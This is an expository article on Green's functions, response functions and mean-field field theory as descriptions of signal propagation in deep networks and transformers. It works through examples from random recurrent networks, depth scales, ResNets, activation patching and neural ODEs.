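# Green's functions and field theory as descriptions of signal propagation in deep networks

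## Point sources, Green's functions and the layers of a transformer

A Green's function describes how a very small disturbance at one place and time changes a system at another. Physicists use these functions, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician George Green, to study diffusion, sound, vibrating springs and much else. A deep neural network passes a signal through a sequence of layers, and changing a number in an early layer changes numbers in later ones. Since the 1980s, physicists have applied response functions to networks with random weights. *Transformer Field Theory* (Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez, 2026) applies the same ideas to trained language models, treating layer depth as time and text position as space.

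### A single kick

Take one quantity x that decays when left alone and that an outside source J can push:

dx/dt = −k x + J(t)

The positive number k sets the rate of decay. *Causality and the Kramers-Kronig relations*, a page of course notes from TU Graz, treats the physical case of a particle moving through a viscous fluid. Here x is the particle's velocity, which drag reduces, and J is the applied force divided by the mass.

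Suppose x is zero and the source delivers one kick at time t′, very short and very strong, with a total area of one. (Physicists write such a kick as a delta function.) The decay has no time to act during the kick, so x jumps from 0 to 1. After that J is zero again, the equation is just dx/dt = −k x, and the solution that starts from 1 is an exponential:

G(t, t′) = exp(−k(t − t′)) for t later than t′, and 0 for t earlier than t′

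That is the Green's function of this system. With k = 0.5 per second, 37% of the kick remains after two seconds.

The kick matters because it gives the answer for every other source. Cut J(t) into thin slices of duration Δ. The slice at time t′ has area J(t′)Δ, so it acts as a kick of that size and leaves G(t, t′) J(t′)Δ at the later time t. The equation contains x only to the first power, so the slices do not interfere with one another and their effects add. For ever thinner slices the sum becomes an integral:

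x(t) = ∫ G(t, t′) J(t′) dt′

We can easily check the integral with a constant source J₀ switched on at time zero. It gives (J₀/k)(1 − exp(−kt)), which levels off at J₀/k, the value at which the source and decay cancel in the original equation.

Networks move in steps, so the version to keep in mind is the discrete one. Let

x(ℓ+1) = 0.8 x(ℓ)

and add 1 to x at step 2. The disturbance is 0.8 at step 3, 0.64 at step 4 and 0.512 at step 5, so G(5, 2) = 0.8³ = 0.512. Now add a further 0.5 at step 4. On its own it would leave 0.4 at step 5, and the two together leave 0.912. Since 0.8 = exp(−0.223), the stepwise system behaves like the continuous one with k = 0.223 per step, and a disturbance shrinks by a factor e in about four and a half steps.

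Both examples show superposition, which means that the effect of two disturbances is the sum of their separate effects. They also show causality, because G is zero before the kick. The example in the TU Graz notes is a bell, which rings only after someone strikes it.

A linear system driven at one frequency responds at that frequency, partly in step with the drive and partly out of step. Causality, the condition that G vanishes before the kick, implies that knowing either part at all frequencies determines the other. The equations that connect them are called the Kramers–Kronig relations. An experimenter who can measure only one part can use them to calculate the other, and one who can measure both can use them to check for errors. The relations require a response that depends only on the elapsed time t − t′. The 0.8 rule satisfies this condition because every step is alike, but a trained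 network generally does not, because its layers have different weights.

### Small disturbances of a nonlinear system

Most systems of interest, including neural networks, are nonlinear. *Linear Response*, a chapter of physics lecture notes from the University of Cambridge, explains that finding the effect of a source on a system generally requires solving the whole system again with the source included. Linear response avoids this by assuming that the source is small and that the change it causes is proportional to it. For a classical system, the factor of proportionality is again the Green's function.

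In practice one runs the system undisturbed, records its trajectory, and then follows small deviations from it. If the rule is x(ℓ+1) = f(x(ℓ)), a small deviation δ obeys

δ(ℓ+1) ≈ f′(x(ℓ)) δ(ℓ)

where the slope f′ is evaluated along the recorded trajectory. Take f(x) = x²/2, whose slope at x is x itself, and start from 1. The trajectory is 1, 0.5, 0.125. The slopes along the way are 1 and 0.5, so a small disturbance at the start should arrive at half its size two steps later. Add 0.01 to the starting value and the end value rises by 0.0051, against a prediction of 0.005. Add 0.5 and the end value rises by 0.51, against a prediction of 0.25. The approximation is excellent for the small push and wrong by a factor of two for the large one, and the two slopes alone give no warning of where it stops working. Someone has to try larger pushes, or compute higher derivatives.

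If the starting value is 0.2 instead, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.02, so only 0.004 of a small disturbance survives. The Green's function is 125 times smaller than before, even though the rule is the same. A nonlinear system has a separate Green's function for each trajectory, so a language model has a separate one for each prompt.

### Correlation and response

Two quantities are correlated if they vary together, which we can observe without disturbing the system. To measure a response, we have to push one quantity and see whether the other moves. Franosch (2026), in *Fundamental problems in Statistical Physics XIV*, defines the correlation function as the average product of two fluctuations, one taken a time t after the other, and the response function as the weight of each past push in the present value.

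The decaying quantity from above shows the difference if random noise of strength D drives it. Helias and Dahmen (2019), in *Statistical field theory for neural networks*, define the response as the limit of an experiment: give a kick of size ε, subtract the average course without the kick, divide by ε and let ε shrink. Apart from a sign convention, their calculation gives

- correlation between times s and t: (D/2k) exp(−k|t − s|)
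- response at t to a kick at s: exp(−k(t − s)) if t is later than s, otherwise 0

The correlation is symmetric in time, so yesterday's value can be estimated from today's as well as today's can from yesterday's. The response is not symmetric, because a disturbance affects only later values.

In this example, however, the correlation and the response are closely related. For t later than s, the response is the derivative of the correlation with respect to t, multiplied by −2/D. This is a simple case of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which holds for systems in thermal equilibrium. Under the theorem, as Franosch explains, the response equals minus the time derivative of the correlation function, divided by the thermal energy. A physicist can therefore simulate a fluid at rest, measure its fluctuations, and work out how it would respond to a force without applying one. Einstein's relation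 between a particle's rate of diffusion and its mobility under a force is a special case of the theorem.

A language model processing a prompt is not in thermal equilibrium, so correlations between its internal values can't be assumed to show how one would respond to a change in another. Two values may rise and fall together across a thousand prompts only because both depend on the same word, in which case changing one would not affect the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between probing, which trains a simple classifier on internal states and finds correlations, and altering those states, which is necessary to learn about causes.

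### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In the standard description, from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the model keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

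*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at one position as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention term + feed-forward term

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the available positions, takes the weighted sum of their linearly transformed vectors, and adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues separate the mixing of positions by the weights from the linear transformation, which acts on each vector alone. Attention would be linear if the weights were fixed, but they depend on the stream, so a disturbance changes both the content that attention moves and how much it takes from each position.

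The feed-forward part is a small nonlinear network that works on each position separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that components at different layers and positions can therefore affect one another only through the residual stream. Any influence of one token on the prediction at another must pass through attention at least once.

The term h(ℓ−1) on the right-hand side is the skip connection, which carries a layer's input to its output unchanged. A layer that added nothing would therefore pass on every disturbance at full strength, and whatever a layer does add stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. The 0.8 rule also fits this form when written as x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) − 0.2 x(ℓ), a skip connection plus a layer that removes a fifth of its input.

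Language models of this kind also have a causal mask, which limits attention at each position to that position and earlier ones. A disturbance therefore travels only towards later layers and later tokens. Only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from there. A final matrix turns the final vector at that position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

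The model also normalises the vector to a standard size before it enters a layer, and again before the final matrix. Elhage and colleagues mostly leave this step out, since up to a scale factor it merges with the neighbouring weights. But the scale factor depends on the vector, so derivatives have to account for it. For example, if the vector is stretched slightly along its own direction, normalising undoes almost all of the change.

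### Jacobians, patches and the logit difference

For a function with many inputs and outputs, the single slope f′ becomes the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in output i per unit of change in input j. In a toy model with two token positions and one number at each, a layer might leave position 1 unchanged and add 0.3 times the number at position 1 to position 2. Its Jacobian then has the rows (1, 0) and (0.3, 1). The ones come from the skip connection, and the zero comes from the causal mask, which prevents position 2 from affecting position 1. The Jacobian of two such layers in a row is the product of their matrices, with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 1). The 0.6 is the sum of two routes, 0.3 each, because a disturbance can cross to position 2 in either the first layer or the second.

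The Jacobian of a stack of layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians, taken in order and evaluated along the undisturbed run. It corresponds to 0.8³ in the one-number example. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez call the block of this Jacobian that links a position at one layer to a position at a later layer a Green operator. In a model with 4,096 numbers per position, each block has almost 17 million entries.

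People who study the insides of language models more often make large changes. In activation patching, they replace an internal state with the corresponding state from a different run and measure the effect on the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example. Researchers run the Louvre prompt and save its internal states. They then run the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one of its states with the saved one, and measure how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. They repeat this for every layer and position of interest. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the patches that affect the answer show where the model handles the landmark. The result applies to this pair of prompts and similar ones, not to the model's behaviour in general.

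The usual measure of how far the answer moves is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* after comparing several measures. It suits linear response particularly well because everything a layer adds to the stream shifts the logit difference by some amount, and apart from the final normalisation these shifts add up. Probabilities are much less suitable because the same shift in logit difference can change them by very different amounts. If only two answers are possible, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 lifts the favoured answer from 50% to 88%, while raising it from 5 to 7 lifts it from 99.3% to 99.9%. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model will push it towards zero,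 which looks like an improvement if the model favoured the wrong answer.

Researchers still use the method in much this form. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) swaps residual-stream states between experimental conditions in three open models, at chosen layers and positions, on 512 questions. It also adds random disturbances of equal size as a control. Any large enough disturbance will change a model's output, so the control separates the effect of the direction from the effect of the size.

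Patching can mislead when superposition fails. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit whose output needs two components, A and B, at once. Suppose the output is A × B, with both equal to 0 in the run that gets the answer wrong and 1 in the run that gets it right. Patching the right value of A or B alone into the wrong run changes nothing, while patching both fully restores the answer. Derivatives taken in the wrong run also miss the effect, because the derivative with respect to A is B, which is 0, and the derivative with respect to B is A, also 0. In the right run both derivatives are 1, so linear response predicts that knocking out both components will reduce the output by 2, when it actually falls by 1. Redundancy can also make patching understate a component's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which other components made up for about 0.7 of a disabled component's contribution,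 so the patch revealed only about 0.3 of its effect.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation, since patching every site separately in a 32-layer model on a 100-token prompt takes 3,200 runs. Attribution patching estimates the effects instead. One backward pass through the model gives the sensitivity of the logit difference to the stream at every site. The predicted effect of a patch is the dot product of the sensitivity at its site and the change the patch would make there.

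But this is linear response under another name, with the patch as the impulse and the product of Jacobians as the Green's function. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez describe their own first-order prediction as a form of attribution patching. A correct gradient prediction is therefore evidence that the disturbance was small enough, whether or not anyone describes the network as a field. The physics vocabulary adds something only if it predicts something about a network that the network's derivatives alone would not suggest. In physics it does more than rename the derivative, since the Kramers–Kronig relations and the fluctuation-dissipation theorem each let someone measure one quantity and infer another. A comparable result for networks might be a law relating two separate measurements, or a rate of decay with depth that someone can calculate from a few averages before differentiating anything.

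## Response functions in networks with random weights

For networks with random weights, we can calculate a decay rate of this kind in advance from the variance of the weights and the shape of the nonlinearity. Because neural networks normally start training with random weights, this calculation predicts which very deep networks will train at all. The method came from the physics of disordered magnets, and physicists first applied it to networks that change over time.

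### Chaos in a random recurrent network

In 1988 the physicists Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers published a model of N units, each of which receives input from all the others. The value x of unit i follows

dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j J_ij tanh(x_j)

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 and has slope 1 at zero. The connection strengths J_ij are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and variance g²/N, and they stay fixed once drawn. Dividing the variance by N keeps the size of a unit's total input independent of the number of units, so the gain g is the only free parameter.

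When N is very large, the behaviour changes sharply at g = 1. All activity dies out below that value, while above it the activity never settles and is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow exponentially. Helias and Dahmen illustrate this with two copies of a network of 5,000 units at g = 2, with the same connections and nearly the same starting state. The copies soon drift apart, and the distance between them grows in much the same way whichever small displacement they start with. The rate of this exponential growth, known as the Lyapunov exponent, is the long-run growth rate of the Green's function along the network's trajectory.

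Nobody has to solve 5,000 coupled equations to find the threshold. The input to each unit is a sum of thousands of weakly related terms, so it behaves like Gaussian noise, and the only thing left to determine is how strongly the noise at one time correlates with the noise at another. But the noise comes from the units themselves, so its correlations have to match theirs. Let c(τ) be the average product of a unit's values at two times τ apart, and C(τ) the same average after tanh has acted on both values. The matching condition is then

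c″(τ) = c(τ) − g² C(τ)

If activity is weak, tanh hardly changes it, so C is about equal to c and the equation becomes c″ = (1 − g²)c. For g below 1, its solutions are combinations of growing and shrinking exponentials. A correlation function has to be symmetric in τ, smooth at zero and bounded, and the only solution that meets these conditions is c = 0. For g above 1, the squashing of large values by tanh allows a non-zero solution that falls to zero as τ grows. The network's activity then keeps changing, and its present activity is uncorrelated with its activity in the distant past.

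The 1988 article stated much of this without a derivation because of the journal's page limit. *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks* (2018) supplied the derivation, expanding an unpublished manuscript from 1988. Later work changed the squashing function or the weights. With tanh, the Lyapunov exponent rises gradually from zero as g passes the threshold. Pazó (2024), in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, showed that it jumps instead if the slope of the squashing function has a local minimum at zero. Units with such a function become more sensitive as they become more active, so strong activity can sustain itself where weak activity would die out. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) studies heavy-tailed connection strengths, where a few connections are far stronger than the rest. The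 sharp transition, with an exponent that rises gradually from zero, therefore depends on the choice of squashing function and weights.

### From time to depth

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, replaced time by depth. They studied plain feed-forward networks, in which each layer receives only the output of the layer before and there are no skip connections:

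h(ℓ) = W(ℓ) φ(h(ℓ−1)) + b(ℓ)

Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh, applied to each unit separately. The weights W have variance σ_w²/N, and the biases b, which are constant offsets, have variance σ_b². Each layer has new random weights, unlike a recurrent network, which uses the same weights at every time step. This makes the theory easier because a layer's inputs are independent of its weights.

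Let q(ℓ) be the average squared value of the units in layer ℓ. Each unit adds up N products of a weight and an incoming activity. The variance of the sum is N times σ_w²/N times the average squared activity, and the bias adds σ_b². So

q(ℓ) = σ_w² E[φ(h)²] + σ_b²

where E is the average over a Gaussian h with mean zero and variance q(ℓ−1). This is a mean-field theory: a single average stands in for all N units, and one recursion carries it from layer to layer.

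The error function erf, an S-shaped curve much like tanh, gives the easiest example because the average has the closed form (2/π) arcsin(2q/(1 + 2q)). With σ_w² = 1.2 and σ_b² = 0.1, q = 0.5 gives an average of exactly 1/3, so the next q is 1.2/3 + 0.1 = 0.5 again. Starting from q = 1, the next four layers give 0.66, 0.56, 0.53 and 0.51, so the size of the input soon has little effect on q. In tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer, Poole and colleagues found that q often settles within four layers.

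Now add a small disturbance u to the units of one layer. Unit i of the next layer changes by Σ_j W_ij φ′(h_j) u_j. The weights are independent with mean zero, so when we square this sum and average over the weights, only the squared terms survive. The average squared disturbance is therefore multiplied by

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(h)²]

at each layer, with h now at its settled variance. This links mean-field theory to the Green's function. The disturbance passes through a product of Jacobians, one per layer, and χ gives the average squared effect of each of them. Over L layers the average squared response is χ to the power L, and nobody has had to build a network or differentiate one.

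In the example χ is 0.88, so the squared disturbance shrinks by 12% per layer. Raising σ_w² to 4 with σ_b² unchanged moves the settled q to about 2.64 and χ to about 1.5, so disturbances grow. The line χ = 1 separates the phases that Poole and colleagues call ordered and chaotic.

The phase also determines whether two different inputs converge as they pass through the network. Let c be their correlation within a layer, defined as the average product of corresponding units divided by q. Once both inputs have settled to the same size, their average squared difference is 2q(1 − c), so they are identical when c = 1. In the ordered example, a starting correlation of 0.6 rises to 0.67 and 0.72 in the next two layers and reaches 0.92 after ten. Eventually the network gives nearly the same output whatever its input. In the chaotic phase, even very similar inputs separate until their correlation settles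 at some value below 1. Poole and colleagues found that correlations typically take about 20 layers to settle, compared with four for the size.

They called this transient chaos because a network of finite depth stops before any long-run behaviour sets in. They were interested in what deep networks can compute. When they fed a circle of inputs into a chaotic network, the circle's image became more tangled with each layer, and its total curvature grew exponentially with depth.

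### How deep a network can train

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned χ into a length. In the ordered phase, 1 − c shrinks by a factor χ per layer once it is small, so after L layers it has shrunk by exp(−L/ξ), where

ξ = −1/ln χ

This depth scale is about 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9, about 99.5 for χ = 0.99, and infinite at χ = 1. Since 1 − c measures a squared difference, the difference itself takes twice as many layers to shrink by a factor of e. In the chaotic phase, the correlation approaches a value below 1, and the depth scale depends on the average of φ′(h₁)φ′(h₂) for two inputs with that correlation. The size of a single input has its own, much shorter depth scale, which is 1.2 layers in the example above, compared with 8.0 for the correlation.

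The same χ governs gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights. Gradients pass backwards through the same Jacobians, so they vanish exponentially in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. The derivation treats the weights on the backward pass as independent of those on the forward pass, although they are the same weights. To see whether this matters, Schoenholz and colleagues measured gradients in random networks of 240 layers with 300 units each, using the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. The gradients rose or fell exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rate. The match was worse near χ = 1, mainly because real layers have finite width.

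Schoenholz and colleagues then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers, with σ_w² between 1 and 4, on MNIST and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Networks trained successfully if they were no deeper than about six depth scales. At that depth the squared difference between two inputs has fallen by a factor of about 400. The limit was much the same for both datasets, two training algorithms and different training times. The theory predicts how this limit varies with σ_w², but the factor of six comes from the experiments, and they had no explanation for it.

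Their most telling test uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step. Two copies of the same input then lose different units and become different, so c = 1 is no longer a resting point and the depth scale stays finite for every choice of weights. The average size of the gradient can still be stable at any depth, so it would wrongly predict that very deep networks train. In the experiments, switching off just 1% of the units limited training to about 100 layers, and the depth scale for correlations predicted which networks would train.

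Here the theory predicted a problem that the size of the gradient did not reveal. Comparing the gradients for two different inputs would still have revealed it, because Schoenholz and colleagues show that the similarity of those gradients decays with the same depth scale. The theory identified which comparison to make and gave a number for it before training.

The original calculation covers fully connected layers and bounded activation functions such as tanh. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) extends it to the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. If each activity is multiplied by a random factor with mean square μ, and the weights keep the signal's size constant, χ cannot exceed 1/μ. Dropout that keeps 90% of the units, with the usual rescaling, has μ = 1/0.9, so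 the depth scale is at most 9.5 layers.

Image networks usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018) found that the depth scale in these networks depends on the signal's spatial pattern as well as on χ. The depth scale is −1/ln(χλ), where λ depends on the pattern and is at most 1. Even at χ = 1, a pattern with λ = 0.9 fades with a depth scale of 9.5 layers. Only patterns without spatial structure survive to great depth.

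*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) disputes this interpretation, objecting that the literature never defines "signal propagation" and treats a high correlation between inputs as evidence that a signal has been lost. Adding a constant to the data can change correlations drastically without destroying anything. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a correlation of 0 in the sense used here. Adding 10 to every number raises it to 0.995 but leaves the difference between the inputs unchanged. The objection holds for claims about information, since a correlation near 1 does not prove that a later layer couldn't recover the difference. It matters less for the training experiments, which compare a calculated depth with whether networks actually learned.

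### The response field

The recursions above came from adding up variances. The derivation behind the 1988 model is more general and produces response functions along the way. Physicists call it the Martin–Siggia–Rose–De Dominicis–Janssen construction, after the people who developed it in the 1970s. Helias and Dahmen set it out in full, and two steps of the 0.8 rule, with some noise ε added, are enough to show how it works. A push of size s arrives at step 1:

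x₁ = s + ε₁
x₂ = 0.8 x₁ + ε₂

Start by writing these equations as constraints on the probability of a path. The probability density of a pair (x₁, x₂) is the average over the noise of

δ(x₁ − s − ε₁) δ(x₂ − 0.8 x₁ − ε₂)

Each delta function is zero unless its equation holds, so only paths that obey the dynamics count.

A delta function can also be written as an integral of exponentials: δ(y) is the integral of exp(x̃y) over imaginary values of x̃, divided by 2πi. Doing this for both constraints introduces two new variables, x̃₁ and x̃₂, and turns the product into the exponential of

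x̃₁(x₁ − s − ε₁) + x̃₂(x₂ − 0.8 x₁ − ε₂)

The new variables form the response field. After averaging over the noise, the exponent is called the action.

The push s appears only in the term −x̃₁s. Differentiating the average of x₂ with respect to s therefore brings down a factor −x̃₁, which gives

d⟨x₂⟩/ds = −⟨x₂ x̃₁⟩ = 0.8

where the angle brackets stand for the average. The response of x₂ to a push at step 1 is a correlation between the state and the response field, apart from the sign. The response field is not something an experimenter could measure. Its own average is zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the push. The correlation of x₁ with x̃₂ is zero as well, since a push at step 2 cannot affect step 1.

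Inverting a matrix from the action is a quicker way to get all the responses at once. The action pairs the response field with the state through a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 1), which are the responses of x₁ and x₂ to pushes at each step. Field theorists call such an inverse the propagator, and the part of it that links the state and the response field is the Green's function.

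So far this is a long way round to 0.8, and for one trained network with fixed weights and no noise it returns only the ordinary Jacobian. The benefit comes when the weights are random. In the action of the 1988 model, each weight appears just once, in a term −J_ij y, where y combines the response field of unit i with the activity of unit j. For a Gaussian weight of variance g²/N, the average of exp(−J_ij y) is exp(g²y²/2N). The weights have now disappeared. In their place is a coupling between the units that depends only on the sum

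(g²/N) Σ_j φ(x_j(t)) φ(x_j(t′))

The saddle-point approximation replaces this sum with its average, which works because the sum barely fluctuates when there are thousands of units. This leaves a single unit driven by Gaussian noise with correlation g²C, which gives the earlier equation for c(τ). When N is large, almost every draw of the weights gives nearly the same sum, so a theory of averages can also describe one particular random network.

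### Finite width and skip connections

The saddle point is exact only for infinitely wide layers. Fischer, Dahmen and Helias (2024), in *Field theory for optimal signal propagation in ResNets*, used the construction to go one step further, for residual networks (ResNets), which have skip connections like those of a transformer. Their layers follow

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + ρ [W(ℓ) φ(h(ℓ−1)) + b(ℓ)]

with φ = erf. The number ρ, the residual scaling, sets how much each layer adds to what the skip connection carries. Engineers had found by trial and error that values between 0.1 and 0.3 stabilised the training of some large image networks, and Fischer and colleagues wanted to know why.

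The network can be described by the variance C(ℓ) that each layer adds to the signal. The signal's total variance is the input's variance plus these contributions. In an infinitely wide network, each C(ℓ) has a fixed value. At finite width it fluctuates from one random network to the next, and the action, now a function of the C(ℓ) and their response partners, describes these fluctuations. The action is approximately quadratic near the most probable values, so its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, approximately determines the fluctuations there.

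The propagator is the negative inverse of that Hessian. A single Gaussian variable shows why. If its variance is v, its exponent is −x²/2v, the second derivative is −1/v, and the negative inverse of that is v. With many variables, the same operation gives every covariance. The covariances between the C(ℓ) and their response partners are the response functions, as in the two-step example.

Let a be the amount by which a layer's contribution changes per unit change in the variance that reaches it, and suppose for simplicity that a is the same for every layer. For the input and two layers, leaving out a common factor of the width, the part of the Hessian to invert is:

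| | Rows of the matrix | Last row of its inverse |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | (1, 0, 0), (−a, 1, 0), (0, −a, 1) | (a², a, 1) |
| With skip connections | (1, 0, 0), (−a, 1, 0), (−a, −a, 1) | (a + a², a, 1) |

The first entry of the last row is the response of layer 2 to the input. In the feed-forward network, the input reaches layer 2 only through layer 1, and with a = 0.8 each layer's response is 0.8 times that of the layer before it. With skip connections, layer 2 also receives the input directly. For a = 0.1, layer 1 responds with 0.1 and layer 2 with 0.11. Adding these to the 1 carried by the skip connection gives a total response of 1.21, which is 1.1 squared.

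In a real ResNet, a falls with depth because the signal's variance grows and erf flattens out for large inputs. It eventually falls as the variance to the power −3/2, and since the variance grows roughly in proportion to depth, the response of layer ℓ falls as ℓ^(−3/2). At 100 layers that is about 0.001, while 0.8^100 is about 2 × 10^(−10). Fischer and colleagues compared their theory with simulations of 1,000 random networks, each 500 units wide. The response decayed exponentially in the feed-forward networks and much more slowly in the later layers of the ResNets, as a power of depth.

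These figures describe only what each layer adds. The response of the whole signal never falls below 1, because the skip connection preserves it. However, the output layer also applies erf, so if ρ is too large, the signal reaches the flat part of the curve and differences between inputs disappear. If ρ is too small, the layers add almost nothing and the network behaves like a single-layer one. The output therefore responds most strongly to the input at an intermediate ρ.

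For networks of 10 to 200 layers, Fischer and colleagues report maxima at values of ρ between 0.1 and 0.3, the range that engineers had already settled on. They also give an approximate formula for the best ρ. While the signal stays on the steep part of erf, each layer multiplies its variance by about 1 + ρ²σ_w²φ′(0)². For the signal to reach the edge of the steep part after exactly L layers, ρ² must be proportional to 1/L, so the best ρ is proportional to 1/√L. With their settings (σ_w² = 1.25, σ_b² = 0.05, an input variance of 0.05 and a target variance of 0.25), the formula gives 0.29 for 10 layers, 0.13 for 50 and 0.09 for 100. Because the best ρ keeps falling with depth, the 1/√L rule is a better guide than a fixed range for very deep networks. Other settings matter little, because they enter only through a logarithm.

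Fischer and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing a calculated maximum with values that others had found useful, not by training networks. The argument also relies on the nonlinearity flattening out, which ReLU does not do. But several earlier groups had reached the 1/√L rule in different ways, and the response function explains why one rule works across many settings.

Fischer and colleagues state that deriving the response function does not require field theory, since differentiating the infinite-width recursion with the chain rule gives the same formula. The response function also differs from the Green's function of a trained network because it measures how the average size of a signal responds to the size of the input, but not the direction of a change.

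The field theory also describes fluctuations, because the same inverse Hessian determines how much C(ℓ) varies between random networks of finite width. Each layer contributes some randomness, and the response functions describe how it propagates to later layers. They therefore help to predict the spread between networks, which can be measured without perturbing any of them. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem in physics similarly relates two separate measurements, but the relation here holds only across many random draws of the weights.

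### From random to trained networks

The same method applies to transformers at initialisation, with the tokens of one prompt taking the place of the separate inputs. Attention with random weights averages over positions, which makes the vectors at different positions more similar, but skip connections slow this down.

The theory does not cover trained networks, because their weights are no longer independent random numbers. Schoenholz and colleagues measured whether training succeeded, but their depth scale describes the network before training. The results for ResNets have the same restriction. One way to extend the theory is to treat the distribution of random weights as a Bayesian prior and average only over networks that fit the training data. Fischer and colleagues cite work that does this for feed-forward networks. Theories of feature learning go further and describe how internal representations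 change during training. One scheme from this area, μP, sets initial weights and learning rates so that wide networks still learn features. Bordelon and others used the 1/√L rule to extend it to residual networks.

Even these theories describe averages over many possible networks, and a trained network can match those averages yet behave very differently from a typical random network. If we ignore the nonlinearity, a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and random weights of variance 1/1,000 passes on a disturbance in any given direction at close to its original size. Another weight matrix with the same average squared entry could respond to only one direction. It would amplify a disturbance along that direction almost 32 times and completely block the 999 directions perpendicular to it. Averaged over random disturbances, the squared response is 1 in both cases, so χ is the same. Finding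 out which direction a trained layer amplifies requires examining its actual weights.

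## Depth and token position as coordinates of a field

In physics, a field is a quantity that has a value at every point in space and time, such as the temperature in a room. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez treat the residual stream as a field, with a vector R(ℓ, x) at each pair of layer ℓ and token position x.

This definition can't be wrong, since any table with two indices is a field on a grid. It becomes useful if depth behaves like time and token position like space, because physicists' methods for solving field equations might then apply to networks.

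### From layers to a differential equation

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez write the update from one layer to the next as

R(ℓ+1, x) = R(ℓ, x) + Δt F_ℓ[R(ℓ)](x)

Here F_ℓ stands for everything layer ℓ computes, and the square brackets indicate that it can depend on the stream at every position. The step Δt = T/L divides a fixed total depth T among L layers. Moving R(ℓ, x) to the left and dividing by Δt gives the change per unit of depth. As L grows, this becomes a derivative:

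∂R/∂t = F_t[R](x)

Chen, Rubanova and colleagues built a family of networks on this idea in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018). A residual update has the same form as a step of Euler's method for solving a differential equation, which follows the current slope for a short distance and then recalculates it. Under the 0.8 rule from the first section, each step removes a fifth of x, so five steps of length 0.2 approximate dx/dt = −x over one unit of time and leave 0.8⁵ = 0.328 of the starting value. Ten steps of length 0.1 leave 0.349 and a hundred of length 0.01 leave 0.366, approaching the exact answer of 0.368.

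Chen and colleagues let a standard equation solver choose the steps. For the MNIST digits, they replaced six residual blocks with the solver. The resulting network had an error rate of 0.42%, against 0.41% for the ordinary residual network, and used little more than a third as many parameters. They obtained the gradients by solving a second differential equation backwards from the output, which gives the sensitivity at every depth.

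Networks designed as differential equations can work, but an ordinary transformer has no Δt. *A multilevel approach to accelerate the training of Transformers* (2025) treats each layer as an Euler step of size 1, and nothing guarantees that so large a step is accurate. According to Bethencourt de León and Holm's *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026), taking the continuous-depth limit requires multiplying every layer's contribution by a small number h and choosing a rule for how the layers' functions vary with depth. A layer first adds its attention output to the residual stream, then adds a feed-forward output calculated from the updated stream. Calculating both outputs from the same stream instead changes the result only by an amount proportional to h² when h is small, but the change may not be small at h = 1.

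The choice of rule can change the answer. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, give an example with N layers whose weights θ alternate between +1 and −1. Each layer adds θ²/N, so the network adds exactly 1 in total. If we turn the network into a differential equation by joining neighbouring weights with straight lines, the weight passes through zero on its way between +1 and −1. The average of θ² along each line is 1/3, so the equation adds only 1/3, however many layers there are.

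*A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) instead holds each layer's parameters constant for an interval and then jumps to the next layer's. In the example, this gives the correct total of 1, but every network gets its own equation, with a jump at each layer. To guarantee that networks approach a single smooth equation as they get deeper, we need neighbouring layers to have similar weights.

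### Do trained layers vary smoothly?

Sander and colleagues proved that training linear layers preserves existing smoothness across depth, provided that the weights of neighbouring layers start close together and the initial loss is small. Neighbouring layers then receive similar gradients, so their weights stay close. But in their experiments with nonlinear networks, a 300-layer network learned to map x to −x²/2 along trajectories that cross one another, which solutions of a smooth differential equation can't do. They also tried to train a standard 101-layer image network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by reconstructing earlier states from later ones as if the network were a differential equation, but the training failed.

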